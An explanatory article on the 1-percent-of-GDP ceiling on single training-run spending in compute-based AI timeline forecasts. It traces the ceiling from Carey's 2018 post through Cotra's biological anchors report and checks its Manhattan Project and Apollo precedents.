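# The one-percent-of-GDP limit on training spending in AI timeline models

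## How a limit on spending enters a forecast of AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some high level of ability, such as doing most of the work that people do. Some timelines are based on computation. Developers train a modern AI model by using thousands of chips to adjust its internal numbers to fit a very large set of examples, in one long job called a training run. Bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so a forecaster can estimate how much computation a very capable model would take, and then when somebody could pay for it.

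That calculation requires an estimate of how much anyone would pay. Several forecasters assume that a single training run will never cost more than about 1 percent of a year's economic output. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

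### Requirement and affordability

Cotra split the question in two, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lays out this structure in a visual guide to her report. One half is the compute requirement, the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. Her low estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32, and comes to roughly 10²⁸ FLOP after allowing for the fact that engineered systems are rarely as efficient as natural ones. Her high estimate, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, counts all the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Four other estimates fall in between. For scale, GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020,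 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the report.

Affordability is the other half, and it can improve in three ways. Developers can spend more, chips can deliver more FLOP per dollar (price-performance), and researchers can find methods that reach the same ability with fewer FLOP (algorithmic progress). Suppose the requirement is 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. If later methods need only a thousandth as many, the run takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If a dollar by then buys 10¹⁹ FLOP, the run costs 10¹¹ dollars, or $100 billion. In the model, whether transformative AI arrives that year then depends on whether anyone would spend $100 billion on one run.

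In symbols, the forecaster looks for the first year t in which

S(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ R

Here S(t) is the willingness to spend, the most any developer would pay for the computation in one training run in year t. P(t) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A(t) is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, and R is the compute requirement. Because R is so uncertain, the result is a probability for each year rather than a single date. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extends Cotra's framework, uses the same product of S(t), P(t) and A(t), and calls it effective compute.

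In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Bio Anchors for lay readers, Karnofsky wrote that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date is the point where the falling price of training meets the rising budget for it.

### Why a modeller adds a ceiling

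Spending differs from the other two factors because it is a share of a finite economy. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, doubling about every nine months. Such growth can continue for a while when the sums are small. But Bio Anchors runs to 2100, and if the trend continued that far, a single developer would soon be spending more than its country's GDP.

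The simplest remedy is to take the smaller of two numbers:

S(t) = min( S₀ · 2^(t/d), c · Y₀ · (1 + g)^t )

The first term is the trend, where S₀ is spending on the largest run in the starting year, t is the number of years since then, and d is the number of years spending takes to double. The second term is the ceiling, where Y₀ is economic output in the starting year, g is its yearly growth rate, and c is the spending cap, the highest share of output that one run may cost (0.01 for a 1 percent cap). The cap binds in any year when the trend exceeds the ceiling.

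An example shows how quickly that happens. Spending starts at $1 billion, about where Cottier and colleagues' trend puts the most expensive training run at the start of 2027, and doubles every year, which is somewhat slower than the trend. The economy starts at $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States', and grows 3 percent a year.

| Years from start | Spending with no cap | Share of the economy | Spending with a 1 percent cap |
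|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.003% | $1 billion |
| 5 | $32 billion | 0.09% | $32 billion |
| 9 | $512 billion | 1.3% | $391 billion |
| 12 | $4.1 trillion | 9.6% | $428 billion |
| 16 | $65.5 trillion | 136% | $481 billion |

The cap starts to bind after ln(c·Y₀/S₀) ÷ (ln 2/d − ln(1+g)) years, where c is the cap as a share of GDP, Y₀ and S₀ are initial GDP and training spending, d is the doubling time of spending in years, and g is annual GDP growth. Here that is 8.6 years. If spending doubles every two years instead, the cap binds after 18 years. Without the cap, spending would still exceed GDP, but in year 33 instead of year 16.

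A less obvious reason for a ceiling is that, without one, the compute requirement would hardly matter. Cotra's lowest and highest biological estimates are 13 orders of magnitude apart, or about 43 doublings, so spending that doubled every year would cover the whole range in about 43 years, even without better chips or methods. The forecast would then give a date for almost any requirement, so the date would mean very little.

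### Once the cap binds

Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy. In Cotra's version, as Davidson describes it, the cost of the largest training run climbs to about $200 billion and then rises by just 3 percent a year. Davidson let spending keep doubling roughly every three years until it reached about 1 percent of world output. In his simulations, AI that could do all cognitive work usually arrived before training runs cost that much, in which case the cap had no effect on the date.

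When the cap binds, growth in effective compute comes mostly from better hardware and algorithms. The yearly growth factors for spending, hardware and algorithms multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, and Astral Codex Ten gives about 3-fold a year for recent algorithmic progress. With the 2.4-fold growth in spending above, effective compute grows nearly 11-fold a year (2.4 × 1.49 × 3). If the cap holds spending growth to 1.03-fold, that falls to about 4.6-fold. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year, and at that pace the cap cuts growth from about 4.6-fold to 2-fold. A binding cap therefore matters more in a forecast that assumes slow progress in hardware and algorithms.

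This arithmetic treats the three factors as independent, but they may not be, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithms as improving, over the long run, at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental computation. If experiments slowed in step with the final run in the example above, algorithmic progress would fall from 3-fold to about 1.4-fold a year, and total growth would fall from 4.6-fold to about 2.2-fold.

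It is unclear how far to believe this. The model treats computation, not researchers' labour, as the bottleneck, which the paper calls contestable. It also assumes that AI systems doing the research themselves will not cause a burst of progress. The experimental check, on two families of open models, measured how ability rises with training computation. It did not test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, so that link rests mostly on theory. The cap also applies only to a single training run, so a developer that had reached it could still spend more on research experiments.

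In Davidson's model, the spending limit rises faster as AI automates work, because the limit is a share of output and automation speeds up economic growth. If growth goes from 3 to 7 percent a year, the permitted spending on one training run also grows 4 percentage points faster.

### Which dollars count

Published figures for "the cost of AI" often refer to quite different things, and S(t) is only one of them. In this kind of forecast it normally means the amortised cost of the final run, which is the part of the hardware's price that belongs to that run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives the basic formula:

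amortised cost = (run time ÷ hardware life) × number of chips × price per chip

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 chips at $20,000 each, for a total of $1 billion, and expects to replace them after two years. A run that occupies all of them for 90 days uses 90/730 of their life, so it costs about $123 million. If the developer kept the chips for four years, the same run would cost about $62 million, so the estimate depends on a judgement about hardware life. Cottier and colleagues refine this method by counting the market value the chips lose during the run, at a rate of about 28 percent a year, and adding the cost of electricity. Renting the same computation from a cloud provider costs about twice as much on average, partly because the provider takes a margin.

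The price of the cluster is what the developer pays for all the chips, servers and networking before the run can start. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million for the hardware against an amortised cost of $40 million, a ratio of twenty to one. At that ratio, a run with an amortised cost of 1 percent of a year's output would need a cluster costing 20 percent of a year's output. A longer run lowers the ratio because it uses up more of the hardware's life. The developer can also spread the purchase over several years and use the chips for other work afterwards. Even so, a 1 percent cap on amortised cost may imply a very large purchase.

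A developer's compute budget covers much more than final training runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and later adjustments bring the total computation behind a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. Answering users' requests can also take a large share of a company's chips, but it isn't part of the cost of training. Developers also pay research staff, whose compensation, including equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost across the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated it.

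The industry's capital spending, the broadest figure, is what all companies together pay in a year for chips, data centres and other lasting equipment, whatever its use. It can pass 1 percent of a country's output in a year when no single run comes anywhere near that. In July 2026 the most expensive run on record cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to *The price of the frontier*, in which Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates. But the two figures are connected, because a run cannot use more chips than the industry has bought. According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, with figures to November 2026, the computation in frontier training runs is growing 5-fold a year, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold. Longer runs explain some of the difference. The rest comes from the largest runs taking up a growing share of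 the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely, however much anyone is willing to pay.

Y, the output that spending is compared with, can be national or global. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for all countries. Adding up the output of different countries requires a common currency. Market rates convert each country's output into dollars at the exchange rates that currency traders pay. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) converts it according to what money buys in each country, which raises the measured output of poorer countries, where prices are lower. Cotra capped spending at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy and Davidson at 1 percent of world output, so Davidson's cap allows a training run several times as expensive.

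## 2017 to 2018: The Manhattan Project and Apollo as a measure of what a country will pay

The 1 percent figure is at least two years older than Cotra's report. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) capped the cost of one AI experiment at 1 percent of US GDP because the United States had, by Carey's account, spent about that share of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Carey put spending on NASA during the Apollo Moon programme at about 0.5 percent. Cotra later cited the same two projects.

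### The trend that raised the question

Carey was responding to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute", which had come out two months earlier, in May 2018. It estimated the computation used to produce well-known AI results. Where they could, the researchers counted the arithmetic operations in a model's design. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

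The series runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition model trained on two graphics chips for less than a week in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that Google's DeepMind published in 2017. AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much computation. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the original statement by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computation in the largest runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, compared with every 18 months under Moore's law, the historical pace of improvement in chips. OpenAI later revised the doubling time to 3.4 months.

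According to OpenAI, better chips explained only part of this growth. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually stop the growth but thought the limit was distant. The largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds.

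Spending that grew tenfold a year would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion, a 200,000-fold increase, in a little over five years. OpenAI wrote that the trend could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, but did not predict when it would end.

### Carey's calculation

Carey wanted to know when the largest experiment would become unaffordable, which depends on how fast its cost is growing, what it costs now, and the most that anyone would pay.

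The post estimates how fast the cost of the largest experiment was growing by combining OpenAI's trend with the falling price of computation. At a 3.5-month doubling time, the computation used grows tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but recent data suggested a slower fall of tenfold every 12 years. The post concludes that the cost was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

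The starting cost is $10 million, a rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero that includes the experiments before the final run. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, though other projects also used it. Separately, the final run would have cost about $35 million at the prices Google charged the public for its chips. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that, which would put the final run at roughly $3 million and the whole experiment at $3 million to $10 million.

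The ceiling depends on who pays. Carey reasoned that the richest actor is probably the US government, which could spend "at most 1% of GDP, or $200B". For a private company he used $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year ($22.6 billion and $16.6 billion). Starting from $10 million, he estimated that the trend could continue for about 3.5 to 4.5 years before reaching the company limit and 5 to 6 years before reaching the government limit. If new hardware made computation 1,000 times cheaper than expected, the trend could run another three to four years. For it to continue much beyond a decade, the economy would have to grow tenfold or more every year.

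Carey's footnote makes a slip in the growth rate by subtracting the yearly fall in prices from 0.97, which is the number of years that computation takes to grow tenfold. It should subtract the fall from the number of tenfold increases in a year, which is 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. Cost then grows tenfold in 1 ÷ (1.03 − 1/12) = 1.05 years if prices fall slowly, and in 1 ÷ (1.03 − 1/4) = 1.28 years if they fall fast.

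| | Carey's figures | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Years for cost to grow tenfold | 1.13–1.39 | 1.05–1.28 |
| Years to a $20 billion experiment | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| Years to a $200 billion experiment | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Years to $200 billion if hardware is 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

With the correction, the government would reach its limit four to six months earlier. Counting from October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a $200 billion experiment would have come between spring 2022 and spring 2023.

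Carey used these dates to list the milestones that the trend could pass before spending reached its limit. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years of childhood, for which the median estimate is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the time a private company's spending hit $20 billion, Carey's trend reached about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly twice that estimate. With the corrected rate and slowly falling prices, it reaches about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just enough to pass the milestone. Re-running all of evolution was out of reach for decades under any assumption.

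The slip matters less than the later slowdown in the trend. The LessWrong post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend called for about ten doublings. Berg and Ho's 2025 Epoch AI article, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, put the largest model then known, Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 2,500 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a little over seven years earlier, or a doubling about every eight months. No training run in that time cost close to $20 billion, so the ceiling was never tested. Carey had called the figures upper bounds and noted that the trend might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected.

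Research budgets also set only a weak limit on private spending. *On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, treated them as the natural constraint, arguing that companies would be slow to cut other research to pay for AI. Its author conceded in a footnote that this argument fails if companies keep raising their total research budgets, as Amazon and Google were doing. A company can also buy chips with its capital budget or borrowed money, so one year's research spending is a poor guide to the most it could spend on a training run.

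### Where the 1 percent came from

Carey's footnote cites *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, for the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Carey quotes their statement that the project's three-year cost of $2 billion "comprised nearly 1% of 1945 U.S. GDP". The arithmetic is correct, but it divides three years of spending by one year of output. Carey treats the result as "peak spending" in the footnote and as a share of annual GDP in the main text. Spread over three years, $2 billion is about $670 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of GDP.

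Spending was uneven, and its peak was slightly above that average. Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, puts the peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP. Berg and Ho use the same figure.

Stine puts the Manhattan Project's peak year of spending in 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a set of figures from an audit of US nuclear spending, puts it in 1944. The earlier date looks right. Stine reports that the project took 1.0 percent of federal outlays in its peak year. If the same sum was 0.4 percent of GDP, federal outlays were around 40 percent of GDP, which fits the height of the war but not the first year of peace.

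The Manhattan Project's total cost was about 1 percent of one year's GDP, and its peak-year cost was 1 percent of that year's federal budget, but its annual cost never reached 1 percent of GDP.

The same footnote has a second figure that points the other way: total spending on nuclear weapons was "a little higher at 4.5% for several years following". This also comes from Allen and Chan, who write that nuclear weapons averaged 30 percent of defence spending from 1947 to 1952, and that defence spending was 15 percent of GDP in 1952. Multiplying the two gives 4.5 percent, but it applies defence's share of GDP in a Korean War year to the whole period, most of which was peacetime with a much smaller military. If defence had averaged 6 percent of GDP over those six years, nuclear weapons would have taken about 1.8 percent, still well above the Manhattan Project's share and above the cap. The early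 Cold War arsenal is therefore a better precedent than the first bombs for spending more than 1 percent of GDP a year on one technology.

It is unclear whether anyone had proposed 1 percent of GDP as a ceiling on AI spending before July 2018. In the passage that Carey quotes, Allen and Chan use their 1 percent figure to show how heavily the United States committed itself to nuclear technology. OpenAI's post mentioned only the world's hardware budget. The step from past US spending to a limit on what anyone will spend on an AI experiment appears to be Carey's own, and Carey makes it in a single sentence that begins "So let's suppose".

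The misreading hardly mattered for Carey's purpose. With costs growing tenfold in little more than a year, lowering the cap from $200 billion to $80 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP, would have brought the limit forward by only five or six months. The same mistake would shift the date more if spending grew more slowly. The uncertainty about the starting cost was larger, since OpenAI thought the biggest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while Hassabis's figure was $35 million.

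### Why Apollo has several shares

Published figures for Apollo's peak spending range from 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP because they measure different things. They are easier to compare for a single year. Carey put US GDP in 1966 at $815 billion.

| What is counted, fiscal year 1966 | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo programme, direct costs | $2.97 billion | 0.36% |
| NASA, research and development account | $4.51 billion | 0.55% |
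| NASA, budget authority | $5.18 billion | 0.63% |
| NASA, outlays | $5.93 billion | 0.73% |

*Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, gives the top two amounts. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* gives the budget authority, which is what Congress allows an agency to commit. OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration* lists the outlays, which are what the Treasury pays out in the year, often on contracts from earlier years.

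Stine's 0.4 percent covers only the Apollo programme. Carey's "~0.5%" is based on the $4.5 billion "NASA total", which leaves out the accounts that paid for buildings and the agency's own staff. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, rebuilt Apollo's accounts from NASA's budget submissions to Congress and warned against using the table that Carey used. The table is labelled "appropriations", but most of its figures are obligations, the value of contracts that NASA signed, and a few are only requests.

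Berg and Ho's 0.8 percent covers all of NASA at its peak and is probably based on outlays. Fiscal year 1966 began in July 1965, when the economy was smaller, so dividing by GDP for the fiscal year gives a share nearer 0.8 than 0.73 percent. Shares of the federal budget also differ between the agency and the programme. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 4.4 percent for NASA in 1966, while Stine gives 2.2 percent for Apollo.

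Dreier puts the full cost of Apollo at $25.8 billion, compared with $19.4 billion in the older table. The difference is mostly launch sites, space centres and salaries. If the 1966 figure needs the same proportional correction, Apollo's peak was nearly 0.5 percent of GDP. It was probably a little less, because NASA did much of the building early in the program. Carey's 0.5 percent is therefore about right for Apollo, although it was based on a number that measured something else.

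Allen and Chan divided the total cost of the Manhattan Project by one year's GDP. The same calculation for Apollo gives 3.2 percent of 1966 GDP, so a forecaster using total project cost would have had to choose between 1 and 3 percent. Spending in the peak year was 0.4 to 0.5 percent of GDP for both projects. The 1 percent cap relies on a comparison of the Manhattan Project's total cost with Apollo's peak-year spending.

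### Megaprojects as evidence of a limit

Carey doesn't explain the choice of these two projects, but there is a reasonable case for it. The question was how much one payer would spend on one project, and the Manhattan Project and Apollo are the best-known cases of a rich country directing its resources to a single technical goal. Stine points out that each had one clear aim and one customer, the government. Both also responded to a threat, the first from Germany and the second from the Soviet Union, and a government might well see advanced AI in the same way. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation, as Berg and Ho note.

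The Manhattan Project also resembles AI in how the money was spent. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Nearly three-quarters of the total was for construction and other one-off purchases. Wellerstein concludes that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of research. Training a large model also mostly involves buying and housing equipment, which can produce other things afterwards.

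Neither project shows the most a country will pay. The amount spent is only a minimum, and the limit could be far higher. Nobody set the Manhattan Project's budget as a share of the economy. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and by Stine's account the project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, roughly fifteen times as much. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the work. Spending stopped at $2.2 billion because the bombs worked and the war ended. The dollar figure also understates the resources the project could get. Berg and Ho mention that its priority rating forced suppliers to serve it first, an advantage no company has when it bids for chips.

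Apollo is slightly better evidence of a ceiling. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* calls the spending unsustainable, and NASA's budget fell steeply after the mid-1960s. But the budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and the same page explains that development projects normally cost most well before they deliver. Some of the decline was therefore normal for a programme nearing completion. The rest suggests that American politicians would not keep paying 0.7 or 0.8 percent of GDP for prestige in peacetime.

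Other precedents give much higher ceilings. According to Brookings, the Second World War cost the United States about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, and the bomb about $20 billion, or 0.6 percent of that. If a government came to believe that its survival depended on AI, the war as a whole would be the closer parallel, and the war took tens of percent of GDP. A war consists of thousands of projects and a training run is only one, but even one category of equipment, tanks, cost $64 billion, about three times as much as the bomb.

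Private investment is the more serious omission, since companies, not governments, have paid for the large training runs so far. A government gets no revenue from building a bomb or going to the Moon, so its spending depends on how much voters or legislators are willing to give up. Investors will keep adding money as long as they expect the next billion to pay for itself. Their limit could be far above 1 percent of GDP if they expected AI to do a large part of the economy's work, or far below it if customers were slow to pay.

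Stine made a similar distinction in a 2009 report, when American politicians were calling for a Manhattan Project for energy. Stine argued that the Manhattan Project and Apollo may be of limited use as a guide, because energy technology has to succeed with private customers. Federal spending on energy research peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP. AI partly resembles both energy technology and the two government projects, because it has paying customers and governments also regard it as a matter of security.

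The motive for building railways would be closer to that of today's AI companies, since private investors built many of them in the hope of earning fares and freight charges. But a railway boom is a whole industry's spending over many years, so it is comparable to the capital spending of all AI companies together, and its share of GDP could not be applied to a single training run.

Comparing the megaprojects with training runs raises a similar problem, because the megaprojects' yearly budgets covered plants, rockets and wages, whereas the forecasts usually count only the amortised cost of one run. Berg and Ho suppose that a national AI project spends $244 billion a year for three years, matching NASA's peak share of 0.8 percent of GDP, with 80 percent of it going on hardware. That would buy about $590 billion of equipment, enough for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, thousands of times what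 GPT-4 took. Elsewhere they write off chips over four years. On that basis, 100 days would use up about 7 percent of the hardware's value, so the amortised cost of the run would be around $40 billion, or 0.13 percent of GDP. If the chips were written off over two years, it would be 0.26 percent.

By this measure, three years of spending at the level of NASA's peak year would pay for a run costing between an eighth and a quarter of the 1 percent cap. For a 100-day run to reach the cap, a country would have to spend four to eight times as much, or 3 to 6 percent of GDP a year for three years. A longer run would narrow the gap, but if the Manhattan Project and Apollo are the guide to what a country will pay, they support a cap on amortised cost well below 1 percent.

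## 2020: The cap in Cotra's biological anchors report

Two years after Carey's post, Cotra used the same 1 percent ceiling in a full forecast. Her argument about spending deals mostly with the years before it reaches that level. She justified the ceiling by comparing it with the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

The report estimates when a developer could afford to train a single transformative model. Cotra weighted her six estimates of the compute requirement, which Epoch AI lists in its visual guide.

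| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Human genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
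| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The three neural network estimates assume that the model needs about as much processing power as a brain. They differ in the horizon, roughly how much data a developer needs to tell whether a small change has improved the model. The genome estimate assumes the same processing power but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

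Cotra also assumed that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and that better methods halve the FLOP needed about every two to three years. With her spending forecast, these inputs give a probability of about 8 percent that the computation is affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median falls in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs.

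In the spending forecast, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, both in 2020 dollars. The cost then rises to the ceiling of 1 percent of GDP, after which it grows only as fast as the economy.

### Reaching $1 billion by 2025

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar quotes the report's reasoning on spending to compare it with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, had taken about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cotra began by guessing that some unpublished company model, perhaps one behind Google Translate or Google Assistant, was already two to eight times larger and had cost $2 million to $8 million. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

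Cotra defended $1 billion by 2025 mainly on the grounds that it required spending to double about every six months, which she thought consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. The guess about private models implies that AlphaStar cost about $1 million. Reaching $1 billion from there takes ten doublings, or five years at that rate. OpenAI's 2018 trend implied that spending doubled roughly every four months after allowing for cheaper chips, so she was already assuming a slowdown.

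Cotra also thought excitement about deep learning was strong enough for several companies to fund training runs of a few hundred million dollars with little to show beyond promising research results. That argument supports less than $1 billion, so the remaining factor of about three depends on the trend continuing. Hadshar mentions that Cotra also had a conservative forecast of $300 million.

In 2022 Cotra judged a billion-dollar run by 2025 "a little less likely" because the fall in technology shares had hurt the companies that would pay for it. As of July 2026, the most expensive run on record had cost less than $1 billion. An error in the 2025 starting value shifts the rest of the path by a few years. If the largest run had cost $300 million in 2025 and spending had then doubled every two years, spending would have reached 1 percent of US GDP about four years later than in Cotra's projection.

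### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Cotra expected spending growth to slow after 2025 because raising money and justifying further spending would become "noticeably more difficult" beyond about $1 billion, even for very well-resourced labs (quoted by Epoch AI). For 2025 to 2040, she estimated what a company could pay in 2040 and calculated the growth rate needed to reach that amount, rather than extrapolating a trend.

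The estimate assumes that a company has already spent $1 billion on a training run and thinks a bigger one might produce a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion each. Cotra thought that a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for one risky venture, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that by about 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.

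That money has to cover the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments. Cotra's intuition was that the project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation in the final run. Cottier and colleagues' later figures for experiments and staff together imply a similar ratio, roughly 1.7 to 8.

Cotra divided hundreds of billions of dollars by a factor of 2 to 10 and got about $100 billion for the final run. A company with $100 billion in cash and $100 billion to $500 billion in loans has $200 billion to $600 billion to spend, so the same division gives a final run of $20 billion to $300 billion. Cotra's figure is a reasonable middle value. If the true number were $20 billion, spending would double only every 3.5 years after 2025 and would reach 1 percent of US GDP around 2057. At $300 billion, it would get there around 2041.

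Cotra wrote that increasing spending from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 implies a doubling time of about two years. The unrounded figure is nearly 2.3 years, because a hundredfold increase over fifteen years is 6.6 doublings. Doubling exactly every two years would give $181 billion in 2040.

### From a megaproject to a ceiling on one run

Cotra switched from company finances to national projects to estimate the limit on spending after 2040. She put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about 1.7 percent of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and that of the Apollo program at about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. Based on these costs, she assumed that computation for a single training run could cost at most about 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

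Cotra's figures work out to 0.34 percent of GDP per year for the Manhattan Project and 0.9 percent for Apollo, though the Apollo figure is nearly twice the program's actual share in its peak year. By these figures, her 1 percent cap is about three times the Manhattan Project's yearly rate and slightly above Apollo's. She used the two projects to support the claims that a rich country will put about 1 percent of a year's output into one technical goal and that it won't put in much more. They are some evidence for the first claim, but their budget histories show that they are little evidence for the second.

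Cotra also did not adjust the budgets of the Manhattan Project and Apollo as she had adjusted her 2040 estimate, where she divided a whole project's budget by 2 to 10 to get the cost of the final run. A final run costing 1 percent of GDP would be part of a project costing 2 to 10 percent, a much larger commitment than either precedent.

The best defence of the one-percent cap is that the project would last several years and the final run would be only one large payment within it, so the cap should be compared with the total cost of each precedent. By Cotra's figures, those totals were 1.7 and 3.6 percent of a year's GDP. If the final run accounts for between a tenth and a half of the total, its ceiling is between 0.17 and 1.8 percent of GDP. One percent is just above the middle of that range, but a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could spend at most 0.85 percent on its final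 run.

Cotra's estimate of what a company can raise stops at $100 billion, which would be only about a quarter of 1 percent of US GDP in 2040 if the economy grew as Cotra assumed. Spending would then have to nearly quadruple as a share of GDP to reach the cap. Epoch AI compared the cap with one company's revenue in 2021, when 1 percent of US GDP was $233 billion and Alphabet's revenue was $258 billion. Epoch's report judged it implausible that Alphabet would spend most of its revenue on one training run, but found such a sum very plausible a decade or more later.

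Cotra took the 3 percent growth rate from the average growth of the US economy over the previous few decades. This choice matters little, because at 2 percent the ceiling in 2050 would be about $380 billion instead of $510 billion, and improvements in hardware and methods make up that difference in about half a year in her model.

### How the spreadsheet applies the ceiling

Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could put in their own numbers. It calls the output of the largest national economy "frontier GDP" and has these inputs for price and spending:

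| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost at the start of the period | 2 or 2.5 years |
| Willingness to spend, as a fraction of frontier GDP | 1.00% |
| Yearly growth of real frontier GDP | 3% |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years |

Cotra's documents give two values for the doubling time. The text of the report gives 2 years, as does a version of the spreadsheet that weights the six biological estimates equally. According to Epoch AI, the spreadsheet with Cotra's best guesses has 2.5, possibly because she updated it later. Hadshar also used 2.5, and Cotra reviewed the comparison and confirmed that it made sense to treat this as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. Neither value produces the $100 billion in 2040 that Cotra argued for, and doubling every 2.5 years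 gives only $64 billion.

If spending doubled every 2 years until it reached the cap, the cap would start to bind in about 2042. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so at 3 percent annual growth the cap is $243 billion in 2025. Spending starts at $1 billion that year and must grow 243-fold relative to the rising cap, which takes ln(243) ÷ (ln 2/2 − ln 1.03), or 17.3 years. By then the cap is about $406 billion, roughly twice its 2020 value of about $200 billion. If spending doubled every 2.5 years instead, the cap would bind in 2047.

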